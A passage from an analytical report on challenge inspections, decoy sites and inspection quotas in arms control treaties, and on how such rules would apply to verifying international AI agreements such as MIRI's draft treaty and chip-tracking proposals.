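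The lack of indoor access in the first phase matters little for a test ban, because the evidence is mostly underground or in the air. It would be a serious flaw in an agreement about activity inside buildings, because inspectors could spend almost a month on the first phase without learning whether a suspicious building was a decoy. Such an agreement could keep the phases, but the first would need to include a brief look indoors.

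The host may also declare restricted sites of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, which is 5% of the largest permitted search area of 1,000 square kilometres. Inspectors can work up to the boundary of a restricted site and look at its open spaces. Some can enter for a specific task if the team shows that it could not do the work from outside. A violator could therefore delay access to a small part of the area but would find it hard to close that part off completely without attracting attention.

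### Explanations work better on innocent sites than on decoys

Asking the host for an explanation is the cheapest check in the sequence. An honest host will usually send any records that might resolve the suspicion, but a violator has no reason to explain a decoy well and will work harder on a convincing story about the real site.

In the country where 40 innocent places look suspicious and the violator has added 49 decoys, 18 visits have a 20% chance of finding the violation. If explanations clear all 40 innocent places and nothing else, 50 sites remain and the chance rises to 36%. But if the host's explanation for the real site fools inspectors half the time, the chance falls to 18%, which is lower than if they had not asked for explanations.

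Inspectors can reduce this risk by giving weight only to explanations they can check. A mining company's blasting records, which can be checked against seismic data from several stations, are better evidence than a minister's assurance. Inspectors should also not treat a poor answer as proof that a site deserves a visit, because a violator could then draw them to its decoys by answering badly about those sites. The previous section proposed a charge for visits provoked by unexplained activity, which would give the violator a reason to answer properly.

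Formal requests carry political risks too. Chalmers and Wingo warn that they create a "very public stage", which states could misuse if they don't agree on the procedure's purpose. They note that the procedure would allow vexatious requests as well as serious ones. A violator could send a stream of questions about other countries' harmless activities and then complain that its rivals were slow to answer. The CTBTO has developed this part of the treaty much less than its monitoring network or its inspections. Chalmers and Wingo suggest building confidence informally first, for instance through voluntary visits to former test sites.

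### Removing false alarms in advance

Under the test ban treaty, states may voluntarily report chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, such as large mining blasts. These reports can explain some events before anyone becomes suspicious. States may also let the treaty's technical staff or other states visit the blast sites.

When a state announces an explosion, other governments know what caused the signal and do not need to use an inspection on it. The stations also record an explosion whose place and origin are known, which helps scientists calibrate their instruments and interpret later signals. Notice from honest states therefore makes an unannounced explosion elsewhere easier to pick out.

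A state could still use smaller blasts as decoys, because the seismic stations may detect explosions well below 300 tonnes if the American estimate is right. Lowering the notification threshold to 100 tonnes would close most of this gap, but only if most states sent the notices, and it would require more paperwork from mining companies.

### A treaty that states can only rehearse

By November 2025, 178 states had ratified the test ban treaty. It enters into force only when all 44 countries listed in one of its annexes have ratified it, and nine of them had not. Until then, the inspection procedure has no legal force. *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013) explains that states already receiving the network's data may not formally use it for verification before the treaty takes effect.

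The CTBTO has instead practised inspections in large field exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. It planned a third in Sri Lanka for 2025 (CTBTO, *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*), but the exercise was postponed to 2026 and moved to Namibia. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) gives the dates as 10 October to 20 November. About 250 experts were due to take part, with 150 tonnes of equipment.

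The organisers built the exercise around an invented nuclear test. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that a team of experts had written the scenario and placed physical evidence and other objects in the field. Participants played the inspectors, the host or the states requesting the inspection. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, reported that the teams were searching about 900 square kilometres for the planted sites. That is close to the largest area the treaty allows. Floyd gave no results in the interview, which Kommersant published four days before the exercise was due to end.

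An exercise like this can test how well a team finds evidence in an area it has been given to search, but not how well governments would choose that area from among dozens of suspicious ones. Screening protects a quota when governments make that choice. Organisers could use the same method to test the choice by planting several false events alongside the real one and giving analysts only the remote data. They could then measure how often each kind of site passes screening, at least for decoys of the quality they had built.

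### Checks at the fence under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, far more than the test ban treaty does, but much less time than that treaty for an inspection. If the doubt remains 60 days after a state has taken the matter to the Executive Council, that state can ask for a special session of all the members. Under Article IX, it can still request a challenge inspection at any time, regardless of these steps.

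Once a challenge inspection begins, most of the screening takes place at the edge of the site. US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the timetable:

1. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country.
2. No later than 12 hours after they arrive, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
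3. The host must bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival. If the two sides disagree about where the perimeter should run, they have up to 72 more hours to settle it.
4. The inspectors take over the monitoring of exits as soon as they reach the perimeter. They may also use instruments and take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around it.
5. The host must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival.
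6. The inspection lasts no more than 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it.

The inspectors can therefore learn something about a site before they enter it. The samples might show traces of a banned chemical, and the traffic records might show trucks leaving in a hurry. A site with neither would look more like a decoy, although a clean sample would not prove that it was one.

This saves working days but not visits, because the team has already travelled to the country. A treaty with a quota could use the same procedure to save visits too, by counting an inspection only when the team goes inside. New START came close to this by letting inspectors leave without using up a visit if too few weapons were at the base. If checks at the fence exposed half the decoys and never wrongly cleared the real site, 18 counted visits would have about a 40% chance of finding the violation among 90 sites,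 the same as under a quota refund for half the decoys. The host might object that this gives the other side unlimited trips to its fences, so negotiators would probably need a separate, larger limit on those trips.

The Convention also has a procedure for a shortage of inspectors. Before making a request, a state may ask the Director-General whether the staff can act on it immediately. A Director-General who concludes that the staff can no longer respond in time may ask the Council to improve the situation. This gives members some warning that decoys or heavy use have exhausted the inspectorate, but it does not provide more inspectors.

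### What the host can still keep out of sight

Once inspectors are inside, the two sides negotiate how much they may see, a process called managed access. This can recreate the decoy problem on a smaller scale, because the host may ask inspectors to choose a given number or percentage of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. If a site has 20 buildings and inspectors choose five, they have a 25% chance of entering the one that matters. Even if good screening gave them a 90% chance of reaching the right site, they would have only about a 22% chance of reaching the right building. The host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the unvisited buildings are not used for prohibited activity, and the value of the inspection depends heavily on how well it does so.

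The permitted protections also include logging off computers and covering electronic equipment. Inspectors at a chemical plant can work around this by sampling pipes and drains, but inspectors at a data centre would be there to inspect the computers themselves. An agreement on AI therefore could not adopt this part of managed access unchanged.

The controls at the exits also have gaps. Inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site, but not personal cars or people on foot. A host that takes all the time it is allowed can wait at least 24 hours after learning the location before it has to record traffic. A violator cannot move a chemical reactor in that time without leaving signs, but it could remove documents, samples or small pieces of equipment.

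### How a violator can defeat the screening

When screening is good, a violator usually gains more from hiding the real site than from building more decoys. If the decoys' pass rate is 10%, lowering the real site's pass rate from 90% to 50% cuts the chance of detection from 90% to 50%. To reduce detection that much with decoys alone, the violator would need 314 decoys, 225 more than it has.

If inspectors visit only sites that still look suspicious after screening, extra visits cannot raise their chance of finding the violation above the chance that the real site still looks suspicious. They can do slightly better by using leftover visits on sites that the screening cleared. In the example, spending the roughly nine leftover visits, out of 18, on a random selection of the roughly 81 cleared sites raises the chance of finding the violation from 50% to about 56%. Inspectors would also learn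 whether the screening was making mistakes, though a host would ask why they were coming to a place they no longer suspected.

Screening does harm when decoys look more suspicious than the violation. If the real site passes screening 10% of the time and decoys pass 50% of the time, inspectors find the violation 4% of the time. They would be five times as likely to find it if they ignored the screening and chose from all 90 sites at random. They would not know this, however, because a badly misdirected search produces much the same record as a search of an honest country, with one empty site after another.

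Software could make that kind of failure more likely. A government watching a large country would probably use automated image analysis to pick out sites for human analysts to study. Small, deliberate changes that a person would hardly notice can make image-recognition software misidentify an object. The software also tends to repeat its mistakes, so a program that misread one decoy might misread all 89, whereas ten analysts who each examined some of the decoys would probably make different errors.

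The calculation assumes that each decoy passes or fails independently. A 10% pass rate could also mean that the program usually rejects every decoy and occasionally accepts them all. When it accepts them all, the inspectors' chance falls to 18%. A violator who had discovered the program's weakness could produce that result every time. If inspectors also checked evidence that does not depend on images, such as records of electricity use, the violator would have to fool two unrelated checks.

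### The price of waiting

Every check takes time, and a violator that knows it is under suspicion can use that time to clean up. Checking satellite images need not alert the violator, but asking it for an explanation does. Under the Convention, the host may have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in, or about 15 if the requesting state asked for clarification first. Under the test ban treaty, inspectors must start work within 72 hours of arriving, so they may not start until nine days after the request. They may have to wait about a month to enter a building.

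Screening can still be worth the delay. In the main example, it raises the chance of finding the violation from 20% to 90%. Even if the delay let the violator remove all the evidence 75% of the time, inspectors would succeed about 22% of the time, slightly more than the 20% they would achieve by going at once without screening. If screening raises the chance to only 36%, going at once is better when the delay would let the violator remove the evidence more than about 44% of the time.

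The order of the checks matters as much as their number. Inspectors should finish the checks the host cannot detect before asking it any questions. They could then request explanations for several sites at once, so that the host does not learn which one worries them most. While they wait for the answers, they could prepare a team.

Secret checks are harder to use when a council has to approve the visit. A test ban request must include all the data on which it is based. Governments may be unwilling to reveal what their satellites can see, and Chalmers and Wingo point out that other states may not understand or trust the evidence even if it is shared. A state could therefore correctly pick out the real site from the decoys and still fail to get an inspection there, because it could not share the evidence it had relied on.

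## What do proposed AI agreements say about challenge inspections?

Searches of open sources found no international AI agreement with inspection rights as of early December 2026. Several proposals include challenge inspections, and the most detailed rule is in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country but lets the United States or China block any of them. Its inspection article has no rule for a visit that finds nothing.

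### What governments had agreed by December 2026

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. An incident channel lets a government ask what happened but gives it no right to inspect.

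Larger groups of countries have not gone further. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty founding a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Searches found no evidence that it has the power to inspect its members' data centres. On 25 November a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in convening talks on non-military AI. The United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Countries this divided over the UN's role in talks are unlikely to give it powers of inspection soon.

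The day before that vote, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) concluded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that arrangements acceptable to both countries still need research, testing and talks with officials and companies.

### Proposals that rely mainly on tracking chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds challenge inspections in six of them. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, so it does not record how many inspections each proposal allows or who could block them.

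Two of the six are long reports on verification methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) concludes that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Its main proposal is to put special monitoring hardware in data centres and build one data centre that both sides trust, where they could check each other's work without exposing secrets. It assumes that a state could train a large model across many small data centres almost as efficiently as in one big one, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too.

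Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips at declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because chips come from a small number of suppliers and a hidden data centre may be hard to detect. Good chip records would also help inspectors judge a suspicious building, which is less alarming if no chips are missing.

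Both approaches work best at places that inspectors already know about, as does a proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) to inspect only the largest computing clusters. Inspectors there might check randomly chosen racks of chips for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates surprise inspections as usable now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Challenge inspections are still necessary for chips missing from the records, so an agreement needs rules about who may order a visit and how often.

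### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement, which would halt work towards AI smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead it. Anyone whose chips have more total computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip (about $500,000 for 16 in 2025), would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

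Article X of the draft sets out how a challenge inspection would work:

1. Any party may request an inspection. The Executive Council, which governs the agreement, may also propose one after its technical staff have analysed the available information.
2. There must be "credible information about dangerous AI activities" at the suspected site.
3. The Council must approve the inspection by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China.
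4. The host must provide access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
5. The host and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors. The technical staff keep lists of approved people for this purpose.
6. Inspectors may make at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory. The Council can change this limit by consensus.

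The drafters modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to block it. Their draft instead requires the Council to approve each inspection by consensus. As written, Article X does not stop a Council member from voting on an inspection of its own territory, so the United States and China could each refuse one, while countries outside the Council could not. Scher and colleagues want the Council's powers to reflect that no agreement can work without these two countries. Under this arrangement, inspectors would have the weakest rights in the two countries most able to break the agreement.

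The consensus rule in MIRI's draft protects the quota from a host's allies, because a rival on the Council could veto a friendly inspection that would waste one of the 20 allowed. Under the Vienna Document, by contrast, an ally can use up one of the host's three inspections.

The draft gives no similar protection against decoys. A cheating Council member could stage suspicious activity at 20 places and appear cooperative by approving every request to visit them. This would use up the year's challenge inspections, and the member could block any increase in the limit. It could also veto a visit to its real site, but that would attract suspicion. The draft bans "deliberate concealment measures" that interfere with monitoring from outside. A host could argue that a decoy conceals nothing, so negotiators would need to ban staged sites explicitly.

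The 24-hour deadline is much shorter than the Convention's, which can be as long as about five days. Searching people as well as vehicles closes a gap in the Convention's exit controls, which matters because a person can carry a computer chip.

Before requesting a visit, a state may raise its concern under Article XI. The other state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days, half the time the Convention allows. The drafters thought even five days might be too long because digital work can spread quickly. This step is optional, so a state could use up a visit on a site that an explanation would have cleared.

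"Credible information" about small sites would be hard to obtain. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres using more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI's threshold of 16 chips is about 600 times lower. Inspectors looking for sites between those sizes would depend heavily on informants and chip records. The draft tries to encourage informants by banning retaliation and offering them and their families asylum. But Article X does not specify how strong the evidence must be, and a convincing decoy could meet any standard based on outward signs.

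### MIRI's other version

MIRI's treaty text for a general audience, published as *Article X* on the If Anyone Builds It website, sets the same limit of 20 inspections but requires only a majority of the Executive Council to approve each inspection. A majority can also change the limit. Under *Article III* of the same text, a conference of all the parties elects the Council and adopts the budget.

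This version gives inspectors a better defence against exhaustion. If decoys used up all 20 visits by June, a majority could add more, and the host could not block the increase alone. However, a majority could vote for far more inspections than a country had expected when it joined. The United States and China would probably prefer the consensus version because, like the Soviet Union in the test-ban talks, they would want to know how many inspections to expect.

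Neither version is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that governments lacked the political will for such an agreement, as did the 2026 conference version of the paper (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that a crisis or strong public pressure could change this quickly. It proposes that the two countries first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials, and only later negotiate limits they can verify. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles the second step.

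### Judges and resident inspectors

Two proposals from 2026 would avoid a council vote. The first covers bans on AI research, which are harder to check than limits on large data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

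Scher lists international search warrants for buildings, files and computers among 28 ways to check such bans. An international judge might have to approve each warrant. The host country would consent to the judge's appointment in advance but could not veto a particular search. The judge could also examine secret evidence in private, which might help a government unwilling to show its satellite images to a council. Scher mentions the judge only as a possible feature and does not suggest a standard of evidence or a limit on the number of warrants.

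The other proposal would replace counted visits with permanent inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) calls this "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could question staff and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The idea has a precedent in the INF Treaty. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

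If inspectors are stationed permanently at known companies, a state cannot exhaust a quota of visits, but the inspectors would not find a secret project elsewhere. The AI Frontiers proposal would try to detect one by comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips that each side declares, and by checking satellite images and electricity use. Public information alone would not be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million less clearly accounted for. Chip makers' records would presumably fill many of those gaps. If some chips were still missing, inspectors would need a right to visit suspicious buildings, which the AI Frontiers proposal does not describe.

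### Triggers that need no accuser

A proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, published through the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in June 2026, puts continuous monitoring first and visits second. It came out of a two-day research event in April for about 60 arms control specialists and students. The team used a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015.

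In the database's treaties between two countries, the countries inspect each other in 95% of the mechanisms. In treaties with more members, an international organisation provides the inspectors in about 47%. Such organisations also use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. From this the team concluded that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate, backed by a worldwide monitoring network. The network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with measurements that operators volunteer.

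Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important facilities and other visits when a state requested one or the data showed something unusual. Unusual computing activity could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically. No state would then have to accuse another, which could overcome the reluctance that has left the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections unused. An inspection that found nothing would also do less political damage, because no state would have wrongly accused another.

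*Who Watches?*, by a second team at the same event (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), found that international bodies ran nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the database but only 21% of all mechanisms. The team took this as a sign that institutional credibility matters when relations are hostile, but still recommended that governments start with bilateral oversight of AI companies and build an international inspectorate later. Thirteen is a small sample, and the database counts rights written into treaties, not inspections that took place.

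Staged anomalies can also set off an automatic trigger. A government that suspects a decoy can save its visit, but not if the trigger always leads to an inspection. If such a trigger shared a yearly quota of 20 visits and inspectors responded to anomalies in order, a violator could stage 20 anomalies in January and start its real project in February with no risk of a challenge inspection for the rest of the year. If inspectors instead chose 20 anomalies at random from 90, they would have a 22% chance of reaching the real one.

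Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer no defence against staged anomalies. They list calibrating the triggers as future work, but better calibration alone would not solve the problem. If the treaty published the threshold, a violator would know how unusual a decoy had to look to trigger an inspection and how inconspicuous the real project had to be to avoid one. If the inspectorate kept the threshold secret, an honest host could not tell whether a visit was justified.

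The variety of data in the proposed network would help somewhat, because a violator would have to fake electricity use, chip imports and cloud activity consistently. This argument is not in the proposal itself. Data that operators volunteer would be the least useful, because the violator could control it. Negotiators could also give automatic visits a separate quota, so that staged anomalies could not use up the quota for inspections that states request.

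### Why better monitoring may mean fewer visits

In an August 2026 article, Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. His example is a deal in which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, inspectors might need data on the number of chips, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The same data could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work.

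AI tools increase the risk of spying because they can extract more from the same information. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival could learn from the stored data with future tools. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads states to restrict access, which leaves doubts about compliance. Opponents at home then use these doubts to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying.

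Daley does not apply this to inspection quotas, but a calculation shows how it could affect them. Suppose a government will tolerate a fixed loss of secrets each year and so accepts 20 visits. If better tools double what inspectors learn from each visit, it will accept only ten. With 90 suspicious sites, one of which holds the violation, the chance of finding it falls from 22% to 11%. The same tools might also help inspectors rule out decoys remotely. If they cleared half the decoys without clearing the real site, ten visits would again give a 22% chance. If they cleared nine in ten, ten visits would cover nearly every remaining site.

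Better tools allow a smaller quota only if they improve screening at least as much as they increase the loss of secrets from a visit. Continuous monitoring also reveals secrets, so a state that has already given a monitoring network its electricity and computing data may feel that it can risk only a few visits as well. The Alva Myrdal Centre's plan might therefore reduce both the need for inspections and the number that states would accept.

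An AI Frontiers article takes the opposite view of secrecy, arguing that inspectors would reveal little that rivals could not already obtain, because employees change jobs, companies publish research and governments can hack or bribe their way into laboratories. This argument is reasonable for commercial secrets but weaker for military and intelligence data centres, which are better guarded and may be where a state would hide a forbidden project. MIRI's draft allows more technical monitoring and less physical access at sensitive declared facilities, but Article X makes no similar concession for challenge inspections.

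To reduce information leaks, Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown ways to reduce these leaks in six limited tasks, but not across a whole agreement with a hostile government. Daley also wants the two countries to test verification methods together before their negotiating positions harden. He calls for a rapid challenge process but does not say how many challenges it should allow.

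Daley also warns that opponents can present any imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. An opponent could use decoy calculations this way, citing the 81 visits needed for a 90% chance of finding the real site among 90 without mentioning screening, the cost of decoys or the penalty for being caught.

### The rules still missing

| | MIRI draft, 2025 | MIRI treaty text | Alva Myrdal Centre | Whole-lab inspection | Search warrants |
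|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a visit | Any party or the Council | Any party or the Council | A party, a routine schedule or an automatic trigger | Inspectors are already there | Not specified |
| Evidence needed | "Credible information" | "Credible information" | An anomaly, for automatic visits | None | Not specified |
| Who can block it | Any Council member | Half the Council | Not specified | The host, by withdrawing access | Perhaps a judge |
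| Yearly limit for each country | 20 | 20 | Not specified | None | Not specified |
| Who pays | The Council sets the budget | The conference adopts the budget | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Effect of an empty visit | Uses one of the 20 | Uses one of the 20 | Not specified | None | Not specified |

Even MIRI's Article X omits rules that older treaties contain. It does not limit the size of a suspected site or the length of a visit, which the CFE Treaty capped at 65 square kilometres and 24 hours. It also sets no limit on how many teams a host must admit at once or how much of the quota any one state may use, and it does not specify whether a visit counts against the quota if the host delays the team until the evidence is gone.

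The article sets no penalty for a host that stages a decoy or a state that requests inspections in bad faith, and it does not restore a visit that inspectors used on a proven decoy. The Council might deal with some of these cases under Article XI, which lets it require extra monitoring or make a state give up AI hardware, but only after it finds a violation. With two members deciding by consensus, a member that staged a decoy on its own territory could block that finding. MIRI's draft leaves some monitoring details to an annex, and negotiators could add the missing inspection rules in an annex too.

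## Which combination of rules would hold up at AI data centres?

Refunding quotas, releasing visits in portions, screening, and charging for decoys would together hold up well against a state that stages many cheap decoys. In an illustration with 90 suspicious sites and a secret 90-day training run, inspectors find the run 69% to 84% of the time under the full combination, compared with at most 20% under a fixed quota of 18. The combination does badly against a few decoys that pass every remote check. Negotiators would need separate rules for a state that refuses entry, a state whose allies use up its quota, and an inspecting state that wants to spy.

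### How many sites there are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware through satellite images and permits, covered 99 AI data centres in late November 2026. The computers at these sites can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. The United States has more of the sites than any other country, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* list is far from complete. In September, it covered 86 sites and estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI computing power. The list began with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *introducing the frontier data centers hub*, so its growth partly reflects wider coverage. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a count of more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. Many of those are probably small or unfinished, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute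 Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to only about an eighth of the world's AI computing power.

A quota of 18 would cover fewer than a fifth of Epoch's 99 sites in a year. But those sites are already known, and challenge inspections matter most at undeclared sites. Many lawful buildings could look suspicious from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, which draw power around the clock much as AI chips do. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. The figure of 90 suspicious sites in the running example is invented, but a large country could plausibly have that many.

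A small quota of random visits would be very unlikely to find very small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide a cluster of 16 H100 chips behind their own meter. If a violator split a large training run among 131 such clusters, inspectors choosing sites at random would need 2,649 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. With 18 visits a year, their chance would be about 2%, so a small quota can work only after other evidence has narrowed the search.

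### A run can end before the quota renews

A hidden tank depot will probably still be there when inspectors get a new quota next January, but a training run may be over by then, and its operator can copy the finished model elsewhere.

In a comment on *empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an Epoch researcher wrote that large runs often took up to 90 days, giving Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It calculated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who waited for better chips and methods would overtake them. Parshall, who also counts growth in spending, puts the limit at about four and a half months.

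An agreement that slowed AI progress would change this calculation, because a violator whose rivals were held back could take more time. Parshall estimates that a run of up to two years could then be worth starting. Inspectors would have two yearly quotas to find a run that long.

A violator who wants to finish sooner needs more chips, which makes the site easier to see. The table scales Parshall's figure of about 20,000 H100s for a two-year run of 10²⁷ operations, using the same efficiency at every size.

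| Operations in the training run | H100s needed over two years | H100s needed over 90 days | Power for the 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 20 | 160 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 200 | 1,600 | 2.6 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 2,000 | 16,000 | 26 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 20,000 | 160,000 | 260 megawatts |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ operations to train. A 90-day training run ten times that size would need 26 megawatts. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use 10 megawatts or more, unless the violator conceals the site or splits it up. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations would need about twice the computing power of Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips.

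The problem of short runs is therefore worst under a strict agreement. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a violator could finish one of that size in 90 days with about 160 chips.

### What inspectors have to establish

An AI chip, unlike an extra tank in a depot, is usually not a violation in itself. The same data centre may train new models and run existing ones for customers, and an operator could switch from banned work to lawful work before inspectors reached the server room.

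For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates accounting for all the work done at known data centres from making sure that there are no hidden ones. Challenge inspections suit the second task better. Under an agreement like MIRI's, a large group of chips in an unregistered building breaks the rules whatever the chips are doing. At known data centres, inspectors would need continuous monitoring or reliable records of past work. The calculations below therefore treat all 90 suspicious sites as undeclared.

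Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an inspection of a declared data centre. The operator first sends a floor plan and a list of serial numbers. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the list, photograph them and write a report. Avellar and Grunewald do not estimate how long this would take. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 84 hours for a challenge inspection, so four days per site is a reasonable assumption for one team.

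A team checking 75 chips a day could check a useful sample in four days. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. But even 1% is a lot at the largest sites. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the biggest on Epoch's list, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, and 1% of that could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days.

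Inspectors also have to make sure that the chips are real. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. Unlike decoys, the replicas were meant to make a violation look innocent. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works and to look for tampered labels.

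The rules would also have to define what counts as one visit to a campus. Epoch treats buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as a single data centre, and one unconfirmed report suggests that Huawei's site could grow to 50 buildings. If each building counted as a separate visit, inspecting a campus of that size would take almost three times the quota. The CFE Treaty's approach, in which one inspection covered all of a unit's locations, would work better, though a campus that large would need a larger team.

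### Three sets of rules

The comparison assumes that one of 90 suspicious sites hides a training run and the other 89 are decoys, which inspectors cannot tell from the real site without screening or a visit. Wasil and colleagues call New START's limited and highly structured inspections a "suggestive precedent" for data centres, so the treaty's quota of 18 inspections is a natural starting point.

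1. **Fixed quota:** inspectors may make 18 visits at any time of year, and every visit counts.
2. **Refunds and portions:** four visits become available each quarter and two stay in reserve for any time of year. Unused visits carry over until December. A visit to a proven decoy does not count, but no host has to admit inspectors more than 36 times a year.
3. **Full combination:** inspectors also screen the sites before they travel, and the host pays a charge for each proven decoy.

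If inspectors can prove that every decoy is a decoy and the treaty sets no ceiling on refunds, the time they have limits how many sites they can visit, rather than the treaty's quota. A team that spends four days at each site could visit all 90 sites in a year. In a 90-day run it could visit only 22, which gives it a 24% chance of finding the run. Four teams could visit 88 sites and would have a 98% chance.

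Screening saves time as well as visits. At the pass rates used earlier, 90% for the real site and 10% for decoys, about ten sites remain after screening. One team could visit them in 40 days, leaving 50 days of the run for screening, travel and delays.

The table uses a less generous assumption, that inspectors can prove that half the decoys they visit are decoys. It shows the chance of finding the violation with one team. All the inputs are illustrative.

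| Rules | Violation lasting all year | 90-day run starting in January, with no visits used | 90-day run starting in July, after decoys have used up every visit released so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Refunds and portions | 40% | 13% | 9% |
| Full combination | 90% | 84% | 69% |

Releasing visits in portions leaves inspectors with fewer early in the year. In January, inspectors with a fixed quota can use all 18 visits on a single run, while those with portions have six, or about 12 with refunds. But portions also prevent a violator from exhausting the whole year's visits by summer. Russia's Vienna Document quota for 2014 was used up by March.

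Quarterly portions are also slightly too far apart for a 90-day run. A violator could start just after inspectors had used the quarter's four visits, and the run might be mostly over before the next four became available. Monthly portions would make that wait much shorter. The interval between releases should be well below the shortest run the agreement needs to stop.

### Many cheap decoys

The table above assumes a state with 89 cheap decoys, and the full combination works best against it. Adding more decoys does not help the violator much at first. If the state doubles them to 178, screening leaves about 18 decoys and the real site. Refunds stretch six visits to about 12, so inspectors still have roughly a 57% chance of finding the run in the first quarter. Under a fixed quota, the chance falls to 10%.

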